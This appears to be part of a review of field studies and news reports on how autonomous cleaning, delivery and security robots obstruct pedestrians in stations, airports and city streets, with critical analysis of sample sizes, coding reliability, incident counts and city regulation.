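Nine groups are too few to show how reliable the robot was. A robot that got into difficulties on one trip in four would still have about a 7 percent chance of completing nine trips without any. The project's manager also made the judgment that the trips went "without disruption". Checking it would require counting the bystanders who stopped, stepped aside or lost sight of their companions as the robot and its group passed, then making the same count in the same hall when the robot wasn't there.

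## Cleaning robots at work in stations and airports

Commercial cleaning robots work among passengers every day, whereas research robots are there only for the length of a field trial. Cleaning robots are also more likely than delivery robots to get in the way, because they have to pass over all the floor they can reach, including the floor in front of doors, counters and gates. A delivery robot needs only one path to its destination and can choose an empty one.

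Suppose a robot cleans a strip 80 centimetres wide at 0.5 m/s. A 4-by-4-metre patch outside a toilet takes five strips of 8 seconds each, so the robot is there for 40 seconds plus turning time. A delivery robot moving at the same speed would cross the patch in 8 seconds.

A representative of Brain Corp, which makes software for cleaning robots, told Railway Technology that robots in stations generally work in the commercial areas and not on the train platforms, because the platform floor slopes. This keeps them away from the crowds at the train doors, but the commercial areas still have queues, shop entrances and people standing around with luggage.

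### Reactions at a railway station

Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2022), in *Findings From A Qualitative Field Study with An Autonomous Robot in Public*, observed how people at a German railway station reacted to a large commercial cleaning robot. Most passers-by noticed it. About a third ignored it, and about a quarter changed their pace or course to avoid it.

Neither figure measures how much the robot blocked people. Someone who changes course 5 metres ahead of the robot has evaded it but loses almost no time, unlike someone who has to wait for it to clear a doorway. "Ignoring" is also ambiguous, because it describes a person's apparent interest in the robot. An observer may well count a commuter as ignoring the robot if they keep their eyes on the departure board, even if they moved half a metre aside because of it.

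### Two robots in an underpass

A later study recorded changes of course directly. Over two days in August 2023, researchers filmed the cleaning robot from the station study and a second robot in a pedestrian underpass in Ulm, southern Germany. The smaller robot, a floor cleaner, was 80 centimetres wide and just under a metre tall, with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. The larger one, a sweeper for warehouses and big halls, was a metre wide and 1.5 metres tall, with visible brushes and a top speed of 1.1 m/s.

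Each robot drove in circles for part of the time and in an offset rectangular pattern for the rest. The rectangular pattern takes up more of the floor and has more frequent, tighter turns. Both robots avoided obstacles by stopping or driving round them.

The team analysed two hours of video, half an hour for each combination of robot and pattern. The analysis covered 498 people who walked through the whole area, and left out anyone who turned off into a side exit. A coder noted whether each person changed direction on meeting the robot; slowing down didn't count. The coder graded each change as slight (under 45 degrees), medium (45 to 89 degrees) or strong (90 degrees or more), and noted whether it began more or less than 1.2 metres from the robot, the outer limit of Hall's personal distance.

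For the larger robot, 64 percent of people changed course, and for the smaller one 48 percent. The cleaning pattern made a similar difference: 61 percent changed course when a robot drove in rectangles, and 48 percent when it drove in circles. Working back from the team's statistical model gives roughly these shares for people who weren't looking at a phone:

| Robot | Circles | Rectangles | Both patterns |
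|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 40% | 57% | 48% |
| Larger | 58% | 69% | 64% |

The smaller robot driving in rectangles disturbed about as many people as the larger one driving in circles. An operator who already owns a larger robot could apparently get much of the benefit of a smaller one by changing the larger robot's route.

According to the published analysis, the larger robot raised the odds that a person would change course by a factor of 1.2. This seems too low. With the larger robot, 141 people changed course and 81 did not, while with the smaller robot, 132 did and 144 did not. These counts make the odds 1.9 times as high for the larger robot.

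The share of people who changed course was a third higher with the larger robot, which is more than its width alone would explain. If a walker is 60 centimetres wide, the band of floor in which walker and robot would touch is 1.6 metres wide for the larger robot and 1.4 metres for the smaller, a difference of 14 percent. The researchers suggest that the sweeper's height, noise and brushes may have made people more wary, and that it also took up more of the space. Because the two machines differed in all these respects, the study can't show which of them mattered. It also can't show why the rectangular pattern may have disturbed people, since the robot covered more floor, came at them from more directions and made turns they may not have been able to predict.

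Most of these disturbances were mild. Of the 273 people who changed course, 168 did so only slightly and 16 strongly, and 95 percent began the change more than 1.2 metres from the robot. But the underpass was quiet, with about one person counted every 14 seconds, and it had more room to avoid the robot than the station did. People who can see a robot coming and have space beside them will usually move aside in good time. The study doesn't show how they would react to a robot in a crowded concourse.

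The extra room may help explain why 55 percent of people changed course in Ulm and only about a quarter evaded the robot at the station. The different definitions probably matter too. The coder in Ulm counted any visible change of direction, even by people who showed no apparent interest in the robot. The station study also counted people who changed only their pace, which should have raised its figure, so the real difference between the two places may be larger than it looks.

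The Ulm study had no comparison period without a robot, so neither percentage isolates the robot's effect. Some people would have changed direction anyway, for example to avoid each other. This matters less for the comparison between the two robots, but that comparison relies on only one half-hour clip for each combination of robot and pattern. A school class passing through during one clip would affect the result for that robot.

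### People looking at their phones

The researchers found no significant difference between people on their phones and others in how often or how late they changed course. They had expected phone users to change course more often and later. Half of the phone users changed course, compared with 55 percent of the others. Among those who changed course, 11 percent of the phone users began within 1.2 metres of the robot, compared with 4 percent of the others.

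This is weak evidence that phones make no difference, because only 38 of the 498 people were using one. In a sample that small, chance can easily shift a share of 50 percent by 16 percentage points in either direction, and the 11 percent who reacted late were two people.

The study also counted people as distracted if they looked at a phone at any point during the encounter, even if they put it away on seeing the robot, so some probably weren't distracted when it mattered. Of the 38 people counted, 27 looked at the robot at some point. The researchers think the other 11 may have heard it or noticed it from the corner of their eye. A sweeper is loud, so the result may not apply to a quiet robot.

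A further weakness is that the people coding the video often disagreed. One person coded all of it, and a second independently coded 12 percent, which would be about 60 pedestrians. The team measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of cases on which the coders agreed and *p<sub>e</sub>* the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

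Kappa was 0.29 for changes of course. If both coders used the four grades (none, slight, medium and strong) about as often as they appear in the full results, they would have agreed on 35 percent of people by chance and actually agreed on about 54 percent. They agreed about as poorly on whether people had looked at the robot and how far from it they were when they changed course.

For phone use, kappa was only 0.13. So few people were on phones that two coders would agree about 85 percent of the time by chance, and these two agreed about 87 percent of the time. Among 60 pedestrians, only four or five would have been using phones, so a few disagreements were enough to make kappa low. Still, we can't learn much from the study about how phone users behave if its coders couldn't reliably identify them.

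Random coding errors usually make a real difference look smaller, so they probably didn't create the gap between the two robots, but the coders' expectations could have contributed to it. Coders can see which robot is in the video, and a coder who expects people to avoid the big one may be quicker to see a slight bend in a pedestrian's path as avoidance.

### Six hours of video at an airport

Brown and colleagues followed a few encounters second by second at their large European airport, rather than calculating percentages. They filmed two robots that the airport already used every day, a chest-high Nilfisk Liberty SC60 and a hip-high Ecobot 40. The six hours of video cover a long hallway by the gates, a transfer hall and a round waiting area. They mostly used handheld cameras, but for one session fixed a 360-degree camera on top of the larger robot. They also interviewed the head of the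 cleaning unit and two of the cleaners who looked after the robots.

The researchers first picked 40 video clips of encounters that had gone wrong or notably smoothly, or that seemed unusual or typical. They studied these as a group, then chose 22 shorter clips, each 10 seconds to a minute long, to transcribe in detail so they could work out how each movement responded to the one before. The order matters because stepping aside before a robot moves means something different from stepping aside after it moves.

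The clips can't show how often robots block people. The researchers mention many hundreds of passers-by but did not count them. If twenty of the forty clips showed someone in difficulty, that would be one incident for every 25 people if 500 passed the robots during filming, or one for every 100 if 2,000 did. The researchers also had no reason to collect every incident, because a tenth example of the same problem would have taught them little. Brown and colleagues call their clips representative of what they saw at the airport, but they also say they deliberately chose distinctive ones, and elsewhere they describe them as revealing edge cases.

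The clips do show how an encounter can go wrong. One clear case is enough to establish that a robot can avoid every collision and still hold people up. The sequence of events also helps to identify causes. If three people are standing still and move apart when a robot drives at them, there is little doubt that they moved because of the robot. The robot's own behavior is harder to explain. If it stays still, a video doesn't show whether the cause was the planner, the emergency stop or a fault.

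The filming may also have made people pay more attention to these robots or trust them more. The researchers walked close to the robot in the hallway, carrying cameras and wearing signs, and a member of the cleaning staff was with them. In Ulm there were display stands about the filming, and experimenters stood by in case of trouble.

### A gate that filled with passengers

In the first episode, the smaller robot is sweeping around a closed gate. The area is nearly empty, and the robot cleans around the counter without bothering anyone. Then a plane arrives and its passengers start coming through the gate. The robot drives into the gate area and gets stuck in the crowd behind a luggage trolley. It does not free itself, so the cleaning supervisor has to take over and drive it away. Brown and colleagues write in one place that the robot blocked the passengers' way and in another that they only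 had to walk around it.

The robot was in a good place to clean until the plane arrived. A local planner that computes only a few seconds ahead can't predict that the floor is about to fill up, and by the time the robot's sensors detect the crowd, there may be no way out. Suppose 180 passengers come through in ten minutes, or one every 3.3 seconds. If the robot needs 6 seconds to cross their path, nearly two people will reach it before it gets across, so a cautious planner will keep waiting for a gap.

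The airport knew when the plane was due. Better prediction of how people walk would not have helped much, because the passengers were still on board. An operator could use live flight data to put a keepout zone around each gate from a few minutes before an arrival until the crowd has gone, adjusting it for delays and gate changes. The zone would have to start early enough for the robot to get out before the doors open, or the robot would drive into the passengers as it left.

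At this airport the cleaning staff did that planning themselves. They preferred to run the robots at night, when the gates were quieter, and stepped in when a robot got too close to people. The researchers in Ulm also suggest using such robots at less crowded times. Scheduling is probably the simplest remedy for this kind of failure, but floors also get dirty during the day, and some airports are busy for most of the night.

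### A stop that turned into a race

The second episode is the clearest example of the halting problem. A couple and a mother with her child are walking across a hall towards a robot that is crossing their path. The two groups are close to each other but not together. The robot stops directly in front of them. If it had kept going, it would probably have been out of the way by the time they arrived.

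Both parties stop too. For a few seconds nobody moves, and the robot gives no sign of whether it is letting them pass. Then they start to walk round it, one party to the left and the other to the right. Almost immediately the robot sets off again, into the path of the mother and child. The mother pulls the child along by the hand as they hurry past. The robot turns slightly towards them as they go, and the couple look back and stare.

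The stop was probably unnecessary. A robot one metre long has to travel 1.6 metres to clear the path of a person 60 centimetres wide. At 0.7 m/s this takes 2.3 seconds, and somebody walking at 1.3 m/s covers 3 metres in that time. If the pedestrians were more than 3 metres away when the robot reached their path, it would have been more considerate to keep going, but a robot that stops whenever somebody comes near doesn't calculate whether it has time to pass.

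The robot did more harm by restarting than by stopping. The video doesn't show why it set off when it did, but a simple stop zone of the kind in Nav2's Collision Monitor would produce this sequence. The robot stays put while people stand in the zone in front of it. When they give up waiting and step aside to go round, they leave the zone, and the robot is free to drive just as they have committed to their new path. People who wait for the robot to go first may wait indefinitely, because their presence keeps it stopped.

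Brown and colleagues take the idea of the halting problem from earlier research on self-driving cars. Some of these cars stopped in traffic as if to give way, then moved off just as the other driver did, causing a standoff. Pedestrians get into such standoffs too, but they usually end them quickly by adjusting to each other. With the robot in the hall, the mother had to do all the adjusting.

A stationary cleaning robot gives people little information. According to *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*, such a robot currently responds to an obstacle by waiting without speaking. Brain Corp's representative told Railway Technology that the company's robots wait for a person in the way to move, or move out of the way themselves and then return to their cleaning path. If the person stands still for a long time, the representative said,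 the robot drives round them.

These rules are sensible, but a bystander can't tell which one the robot is about to follow, or whether it has broken down, because it looks the same in each case until it moves. If it is waiting for them to move, they should step aside. If it is about to drive round them, they should stay where they are, because stepping aside may put them in its new path. If it has broken down, they should walk past.

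### A gap in the café queue

In the third episode, recorded by the larger robot's 360-degree camera, three people are queuing at an airport café, a man in front and two women behind him. The robot turns towards the counter and heads for the small gap between the man and the women. The man steps forward and the women move back to make room for it.

The robot then stops and wiggles slightly from side to side. All three people stare at it. After a second or two, the second person moves to widen the gap further, but the robot doesn't use that space either. Its steering wheel spins fully to the right, then fully to the left. Finally it turns away and drives round the end of the queue, where the third person has to step out of its way.

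The robot treated the queue as three separate obstacles with floor between them, whereas pedestrians know not to walk through the gaps in a queue. A delivery robot might make the same mistake if the gap lay on its route, but this gap led only to the counter, so only a robot that had to clean the floor there would have a reason to enter it.

It also made no use of people's help. The customers widened the gap twice, the kind of cooperation that Trautman and Krause wanted planners to count on, but the robot hesitated. A planner that expected people to make room might have driven through quickly and saved everybody a few seconds, but it would still have cut through the queue. The better solution for this robot was to recognise the queue and clean that strip of floor later.

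The clip suggests that stopping made the disturbance worse. If the robot had turned away at the start, the people in front of it would not have had to move. Because it came close, stopped, tried its steering and left by another route, it disturbed all three people, and the two women moved twice. A collision log would not include any of this. The three were more amused than annoyed, but they were standing still with little to do and may have been more tolerant than someone running for a flight.

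Brown and colleagues argue that a robot should be able to tell a person waiting in a queue from someone standing outside a door with a lot of luggage, since the two call for different routes. The person with the luggage may stay for ten minutes, so the robot can go round them. The queue will move forward and people will join at the back, so a path round its end may close before the robot gets there. A robot can predict whether people will stay or move only if it knows what they are waiting for.

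### The toilet entrance

The longest disruption in the published clips occurs at the toilet doors, where a couple have to move their bags out of the robot's way. Eight people are waiting outside or going in when the robot begins to clean back and forth about a metre from the doors. One of them is a man waiting for his companion, with the couple's bags at his feet. Part of the floor is empty for a few seconds, and the robot cleans some of it. Then people come out, others arrive, and the robot passes back and forth between those waiting, who have to keep moving to make room.

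The man's companion has just come out when the robot heads for their bags. The two pull the bags away, and the robot gets stuck among the people coming and going and finally stops in front of the door. The woman stands and watches it but has no way to make it leave.

Anyone who knows what a toilet is can see at a glance why people are standing about with luggage, why the strip in front of the door has to stay clear, and why an empty patch of floor won't be empty for long. Brown and colleagues call this scenic intelligibility, meaning that people interpret a place and what others are doing there in light of each other. The robot had only the positions of obstacles and a floor to clean. It kept returning to the door because each interruption left some of that floor uncleaned.

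A permanent keepout zone would have prevented this, but the floor outside a busy toilet probably needs cleaning more than most, and a person would have to clean it if the robot never went there. A zone that applies only during busy hours would be a better compromise. Brown and colleagues similarly suggest that a robot able to tell when an area is empty or crowded could plan its cleaning around that.

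Brain Corp's representative told Railway Technology that staff can see in an online portal where a robot encounters the same obstacle every day, and can then move the obstacle or teach the robot another route. This should work for a rubbish container left in the way. It would help with the toilet door only if the portal showed that the robot had obstructed people, and the records may show no problem when a robot stops for people and then finishes its round.

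### Are these robots good enough?

The case for the robots is stronger than the four episodes suggest. For much of the time they moved around the airport without trouble. They mostly avoided hitting people, and the delays were short. The cleaning staff said that the robots saved time and helped the airport look modern. People in public places also cope well with small disruptions, and step round a robot as they would a dropped suitcase.

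A rough calculation supports this view. In Ulm, 273 people changed course in the two hours of video. Day and Karamouzas found that a small robot delayed students by up to about 2 seconds per walk. If everyone who changed course in Ulm lost 2 seconds, which is probably too high for a slight change of path, the total delay would be about 9 minutes. That seems acceptable for two hours of floor cleaning, particularly since a person pushing a cleaning machine also gets in the way. None of the three studies compared the robots with a human cleaning the same floor.

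But Brown and colleagues are concerned with the small frustrations behind such a total, which doesn't show who bears them. Most people lose almost no time, while a few have to pull a child out of the way or move their bags. Someone with a walking stick may not be able to hurry past a robot that suddenly starts moving. A human cleaner would see this and wait, or could at least apologise.

Their other argument, which is harder to answer, is that the robots took over some of the cleaners' work but also gave them new tasks. The cleaners had to bring the robots to the right place, start them, watch them and rescue them. Of the twelve entries in the researchers' list of what they filmed, only four are autonomous cleaning. Five are staff driving a robot by hand, for example in a lift or between the storage room and the area to be cleaned. Two are staff taking over from a robot during its work, and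 one is a call to customer support. The list doesn't include how long each lasted, so autonomous cleaning could still have made up most of the working time.

People also did the parts of the job that the robots couldn't. They swept under benches, where the robots did not fit, and sometimes cleaned again where a robot had already been. A cleaner already doing this work nearby can keep an eye on the robot with little extra effort. Supervision takes more effort when the cleaner has to stop working and walk across a terminal to free the robot.

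Whether a robot saves labour therefore depends on how many minutes of attention it needs for each hour of cleaning. If it needs ten, it still saves most of a cleaner's time, but if somebody has to stay beside it whenever the hall is busy, it saves very little. Brown and colleagues did not measure this. The best evidence from that airport is the staff's view that the robots save time, which deserves some weight because the staff are the ones who rescue the robots.

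Complaints about guide robots suggest that the need for help is common among service robots. In interviews for *Guide robots’ acceptance in organizations*, users and managers reported freezes, navigation failures and robots that sometimes got stuck in cluttered places. One distributor called the products "so raw". The interviews didn't cover cleaning robots and don't show how often these problems occur, but a distributor has no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

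Supervision also affects what we can learn about the robots from these observations. The blockage at the gate ended when the supervisor drove the robot away, and might otherwise have lasted until the last passenger had left. Staff prevent some incidents by choosing quiet hours and stepping in early, so the brief delays at the airport reflect their work as well as the robot's behaviour.

That help may become harder to provide as the number of robots grows. A cleaner can watch one robot while sweeping under the benches, but probably not five in different halls. Brown and colleagues expect that many more robots could turn the present inconveniences into serious obstruction. For one cleaner to manage five robots, the robots would need to move out of doorways without help or avoid stopping there.

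## Street studies and incident reports: delivery and security robots

A delivery robot stuck on a pavement often depends on strangers for help. The nearest employee may be a kilometre away, whereas a cleaning robot stuck in an airport usually has a cleaner in the building. Someone may be watching through the delivery robot's cameras, but they can't press the button at a crossing or drag a bin out of the way.

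### Making room on British streets

Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023) followed Starship Technologies' delivery robots through Milton Keynes and Northampton (*Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*). The robots are knee-high, have six wheels and weigh about 35 kilograms. Two of the researchers filmed on three days between August 2022 and March 2023, and the third spent a week observing robots in Tallinn as a check. The researchers ordered some of the deliveries themselves to film a robot's whole trip. The 2023 paper reports about 12 hours of video, but *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration* (Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti, 2025) gives about 6 hours for the same fieldwork, presumably because the 12-hour figure counts two cameras running at once.

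Most people paid the robots little attention but made room for them. Two pedestrians walking side by side fell into single file and squeezed past a lamppost to let a robot by. Another pedestrian, caught between a robot and a lamppost, turned sideways and lifted a bag out of the way. Pelikan and colleagues call this granting the robot passage.

People who work on the street sometimes did more to make room for robots. A restaurant worker was about to put a traffic cone in front of an open basement door when a robot approached. Over the next ten seconds, the worker kept pulling a trolley further in to make space, and put the cone down only after the robot had passed. The delay was tiny, but it left the open door unguarded for longer.

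A window cleaner also stopped work and stepped aside. A pedestrian would normally speed up a little in return, but the robot seemed to slow down, perhaps because the gap was narrow. The cleaner told it to hurry up and gave it a small kick. The video shows that the cleaner had made room and then had to wait, but someone who saw only the kick might count it as abuse of a robot.

In the most dangerous moment, a robot drove over markings on the ground and braked so hard that its back wheels lifted, although nothing was in its way. The person walking behind nearly fell over it. Somebody walking 1 metre behind at 1.3 m/s has less than 0.8 seconds to react to such a stop, and a knee-high machine is easy to overlook. Stopping is usually safe for people in front of a robot but can trip those behind it. Pelikan and colleagues say they saw many such stops and experienced some themselves.

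Objects also delayed the robots. Scaffolding stopped one for a minute, and a row of wheelie bins stopped another several times, for 30 seconds to over a minute each time. The robot's map included lampposts and crossings but not the bins, which residents know are out for collection and will be gone by evening.

Reeves and colleagues argue that people do most of the coordinating in these encounters, even if the result looks like collaboration. The clips support this for the encounters they show but, like the airport clips, don't show how often people make room or a robot gives way. The researchers also didn't study the staff who monitor the robots remotely, so they can't tell from the video whether software or a person caused a stop. Residents had had time to get used to the robots, which had been running in Milton Keynes since 2018 and in Northampton since 2020. People in a city where the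 robots are new might not make room as smoothly.

### What people film

A few days of fieldwork in two towns will miss rare events. In *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* (2024), Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues looked for a wider range of cases on TikTok. In November 2022 they searched for "delivery robot" or a robot's name, combined with "lost" or "why". They removed duplicates, advertisements, staged scenes and other unsuitable clips from the 612 results, which left 117 videos.

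They then selected the 89 videos in which poor communication by the robot could have caused confusion or trouble. That three-quarters share does not measure how often encounters go wrong, because people are more likely to film a robot when it does something odd, and the search words further favoured videos of lost and puzzling robots.

The videos are better evidence of what can go wrong. Robots got stuck at kerbs and behind a parked scooter, and one drove under police tape into a crime scene. Another made three people stop chatting and scatter. The person filming often misunderstood the robot. One assumed a robot had stopped because it had seen them. Another thought they were blocking a robot that kept turning back and forth, and offered to move.

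At crossings, the robots often waited until there were no vehicles on the road. In one video, three of five drivers stopped for a robot that showed no sign of crossing, so the robot and the drivers waited for each other, the same halting problem that occurs with pedestrians.

Yu and colleagues counted 20 cases in which people changed their path to make way for a robot and 8 in which people stopped for one. Three people stepped off the pavement, one into the road and two onto grass. In 14 cases a robot couldn't continue by itself, and passers-by helped it in 13 of them.

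All seven people who pushed a stuck robot were either filming or knew that somebody else was, and a video of a robot sitting at a kerb while everyone walks past is less likely to be posted. The share of stuck robots that get help in ordinary circumstances is therefore probably lower than in these videos.

The team also analysed 2,067 comments, taking at most 50 from each video. Of the 173 that expressed an attitude to having such robots around, 119 (69 percent) were favourable. Those 173 are only 8 percent of all the comments, and people watching a video don't have to get past the robot themselves. Another 35 of the 173 talked about kicking the robot, ramming it with a car or doing something similar, though it is hard to know how many were serious.

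### Twenty-five encounters in West Hollywood

In *Navigating Shared Space*, Marohn (2025) recorded how 25 pedestrians reacted to meeting a robot in West Hollywood, California, where Serve Robotics runs delivery robots. Eleven veered, five slowed down or stopped, and nine didn't visibly react. Of those who veered, five moved less than a metre, four moved 1 to 3 metres, and two moved further. The sample is small, but because it includes people who didn't change course, it can be used to estimate how often people do.

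Of the 25 people, 16 (64 percent) adjusted in some way. With so few people, chance can shift that share by about 19 percentage points in either direction. A later passage in the paper gives 64 percent as the share who carried on without significant adjustment. This contradicts the earlier figures and is probably a mix-up of the two groups, since 64 percent is the share who did adjust.

Marohn also reports that people veered further on narrow pavements and when a robot approached head-on. That is plausible, but the 25 people were split among narrow, medium and wide pavements, so each group had only about eight and one person changes a group's result by 12 percentage points. Marohn calls the findings preliminary and asks for a larger study. A study of 600 encounters would reduce the margin of error on the overall figure to about 4 points.

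Even a larger study would need a comparison without the robot and a way to distinguish people who were blocked from those who only changed course. The Ulm study of cleaning robots also lacked both.

People's reactions differed in other street studies that Yu and colleagues cite. On a university campus in Arizona, delivery robots disrupted pedestrians and cyclists, who changed their paths to avoid a collision. In a park in Utrecht, most people ignored the prototype robots. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different robots in different places and counted different things as reactions.

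### A cluster of robots in Chicago

Incident reports can reveal problems that researchers following one robot at a time are unlikely to see. A woman out for a run filmed several Coco delivery robots bunched together on a Chicago pavement on Monday 31 August 2026 (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). The pavement was in the Lincoln Park neighbourhood (CBS News, *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral*, 2026).

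ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) reports Coco's explanation that a "sidewalk deployment error" caused several robots to change route simultaneously as they left their station to begin the day. The company said that the robots were back to normal within minutes and that it has since corrected the routing and added safeguards.

If this is right, the cause was in the software that manages the fleet. If ten robots each independently took a wrong turn onto the same stretch of pavement on one morning in a hundred, all ten would almost never do so on the same morning. But if one system sends out all the routes, a single error can bring them all there at once, and better prediction of pedestrians would not have prevented that.

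The robots' local planners may have made the cluster last longer. Each robot is an obstacle to the others, so if every robot stops when something is close in front of it, a tight group can stay stuck. Coco didn't say in its statement whether this happened or whether staff had to move the robots by hand.

Coco's explanation leaves open what the "deployment error" was. It could have been a faulty software update, a bad map or an employee's mistake. The news reports don't give the number of robots, the width of the pavement or the exact length of the blockage, and they don't say whether anybody had to step into the road. Coco is the only source for the cause and the only party with the logs, and it has an obvious interest in describing the problem as brief and already fixed.

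Delivery robots in Chicago sometimes block the pavement even when they are working as intended. In ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes*, a man describes several robots taking up much of the pavement outside a Lincoln Park restaurant while waiting for orders. A company can fix this more easily by arranging another waiting place with the restaurant than by changing the robots' planning software.

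### Security robots in a mall and a subway station

Security robots patrol to watch people and be seen by them, so they tend to work where people are. On 7 July 2016, a Knightscope K5 collided with a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. The K5 is a rounded machine about 1.5 metres tall that weighs around 136 kilograms. The boy's parents said it knocked him down and drove over his foot. He was not seriously hurt.

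Knightscope apologised but gave a different account. It said that the boy ran towards the robot, which veered to avoid him, and that he then ran backwards into its front, at which point the robot stopped and he fell. The two accounts differ on whether the robot kept moving after it touched him. Neither settles whether it should have stopped earlier instead of veering, since a toddler can change direction faster than a machine of that weight.

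The New York police began testing a K5 in the Times Square subway station in September 2023. It worked at night with an officer beside it. The trial was over by February 2024, which the police described as the end of a pilot. The withdrawal is weak evidence about whether the robot got in passengers' way, because the police could have dropped it for many other reasons, including cost, usefulness and the need to keep an officer with it. Because it ran at night, the trial also didn't test the robot in rush-hour crowds. Assessing blocking would require data on how many passengers walked around the robot and how often the officer had to step in.

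### When there is no way round

Most pedestrians lose only a second or two going round a robot, because they can step off a kerb, turn sideways or walk on grass. A robot 60 centimetres wide that stops at one edge of a 1.5-metre pavement leaves 90 centimetres, just short of the 91 that US accessibility standards set as the usual minimum for a wheelchair route. If it stops in the middle, it leaves 45 centimetres on each side, so a walker can squeeze past but a wheelchair user has to wait or turn back.

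In one of the videos Yu and colleagues collected, an elderly woman on a mobility scooter had to stop and find a way around a delivery robot, and a man stepped out onto the roadway. Two commenters said the robot should have given way to her.

Dropped kerbs (curb ramps in the US) are an even tighter bottleneck, because a corner may have only one. The University of Pittsburgh paused tests of Starship's robots after a student who uses a wheelchair reported that one had partly blocked a curb ramp, according to a news report quoted in Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (2021). Someone who finds the ramp blocked while crossing may still be in the traffic lane when the lights change.

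The long waits at crossings in the TikTok videos show how a cautious robot could block a wheelchair user. A robot that waits for an empty road is unlikely to hit a car or be hit by one. But a wheeled robot and a wheelchair user both need the ramp, so the longer the robot waits on it, the longer the ramp is blocked. The robot should wait to one side and enter the ramp only when it can cross, as a considerate pedestrian with a pram would.

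Chicago residents started a petition to pause the city's delivery robot programme. CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* reports that the most common complaint was obstruction, including robots stopped in the middle of pavements and crossings. The petition's organiser, Josh Robertson, said that people who use wheelchairs, walkers and crutches were among those affected. The complaints are a credible description of the problem, but the report doesn't say how many came from disabled people or whether anyone checked them.

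Blind pedestrians face a different difficulty, though these incident reports offer much less evidence about it. Mutual adjustment relies heavily on seeing which way the other party is moving. A blind person may discover a quiet robot only when their cane touches it, and then can't tell from its lights or its swerve where it will go next. Stepping aside to let it pass can also mean losing the wall or kerb they were following. If the robot stops, it avoids a collision, but the person still has to find its edges to get around it.

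The operators' replies are mostly general. Coco and Serve told CBS News that their robots slow down near pedestrians and can't go faster than 5 miles per hour (2.2 m/s), and that their teams review the evidence, including video, when someone reports a safety problem. Coco offered to meet the petition's organiser. Slowing down near a wheelchair user reduces the danger of a collision, but it doesn't help that person get past a robot that has stopped on the only ramp.

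### From complaints to rates

By February 2026, more than 3,600 people had signed the Chicago petition, and over 900 of them had used the form's field for describing incidents, according to the petition's website, No Sidewalk Bots' *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots*. Yet the companies reported only "a handful" of safety incidents to the city for 2025, over nearly 30,000 miles of pavement, according to a Chicago Tribune article carried in Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*.

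Both figures could be accurate. The companies' permits require them to report injuries, while people responding to a petition can describe anything that bothered them. A robot that makes a wheelchair user turn back without touching them has caused no injury, so official records can miss the most common complaint.

Neither figure gives the share of encounters in which a robot blocks someone. The number of reports depends on three things:

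$$\text{reports} = \text{encounters} \times \text{share blocked} \times \text{share of those who report it}$$

The 900 reports could reflect an occasional nuisance or a serious failure, depending on how many of the people who were blocked sent one in. If the robots met 10 people per kilometre, which is only a guess for illustration, they had roughly half a million encounters over 30,000 miles (about 48,000 kilometres). Suppose all 900 reports describe genuine cases of blocking from the same period. If everyone who was blocked sent in a report, the robots blocked about one person in 560. If only one in fifty did, the robots blocked 9 percent of the people they met.

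The share of people who report problems also changes over time. When CBS News covered the petition, it had about 800 signatures. A few months later it had more than four times as many. More robots may have been causing trouble, but more people had also heard of the petition. Some people who have been blocked will never report it, perhaps because they don't know where to complain or expect ridicule. After the student in Pittsburgh described the blocked ramp online, some people accused her of whining.

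Injuries can be hard to count from news reports. The Tribune reported that a 33-year-old man needed stitches after tripping over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus in autumn 2025. Serve said he had walked away without visible marks, though it later processed a claim for him. CBS News reported that a man needed stitches after he turned a corner near his home, stumbled over a robot and hit his eyelid on its flag. Both reports may describe the same incident.

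Databases built from news stories have the same problems. In March 2026, a Serve robot and a Coco robot each smashed a glass panel of a Chicago bus shelter, two days apart. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026) covers both crashes in a single entry, while the AI Incident Database (2026) lists only the Coco crash, based on one report. Totals from the two databases therefore count different things. Both would also include far more cases of broken glass than of people waiting behind a stopped robot, because news outlets are more likely to report broken glass.

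The companies' own statistics have a similar weakness. Coco said the crash was the first of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries. That is evidence that its robots rarely hit bus shelters, but distance driven is a poor measure of how often robots disrupt people, because a mile along an empty street at night counts as much as a mile through a dinner-time crowd.

Complaints are still worth collecting, because they show that a failure occurs, and an operator can use several from the same corner to decide where to look. But they can't show whether Chicago's robots block people more often than another city's, or whether a software update has improved the robots.

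### How cities have responded

Chicago allowed the robots under a pilot programme. The city announced a proposed ordinance for it in July 2022 (City of Chicago, 2022). Companies would need a licence from the city's business department, which would manage the conditions jointly with the transport department. Coco received its licence in November 2024, and Serve began in September 2025. The programme ends in May 2027 unless the city council acts.

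The transport department said it wanted to know whether robots could safely replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". This is a stricter test than requiring robots to do their fair share of the adjusting, and the required injury reports don't show whether robots meet it. City officials also planned to review complaints made to 311, Chicago's non-emergency line, and to consult operators and restaurants, Grocery Dive reported in 2022. This would help officials find problems but, as the arithmetic above suggests, not measure how common they are.

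Individual districts also have some influence. According to 404 Media, Alderman Daniel La Spata said the robots would not be allowed into Chicago's 1st Ward after a poll in which 83 percent of respondents strongly disagreed with having them there. People with strong views are more likely to answer such a poll, so the true share of opponents may be lower.

Other cities have been stricter. Toronto banned the robots from pavements and cycle lanes in December 2021, after its accessibility advisory committee raised safety concerns, and Ottawa restricted them soon afterwards, according to Policy Options. San Francisco's 2017 rules allowed testing only by permit, capped the number of robots at three per company and nine citywide, and limited their speed to 3 miles per hour.

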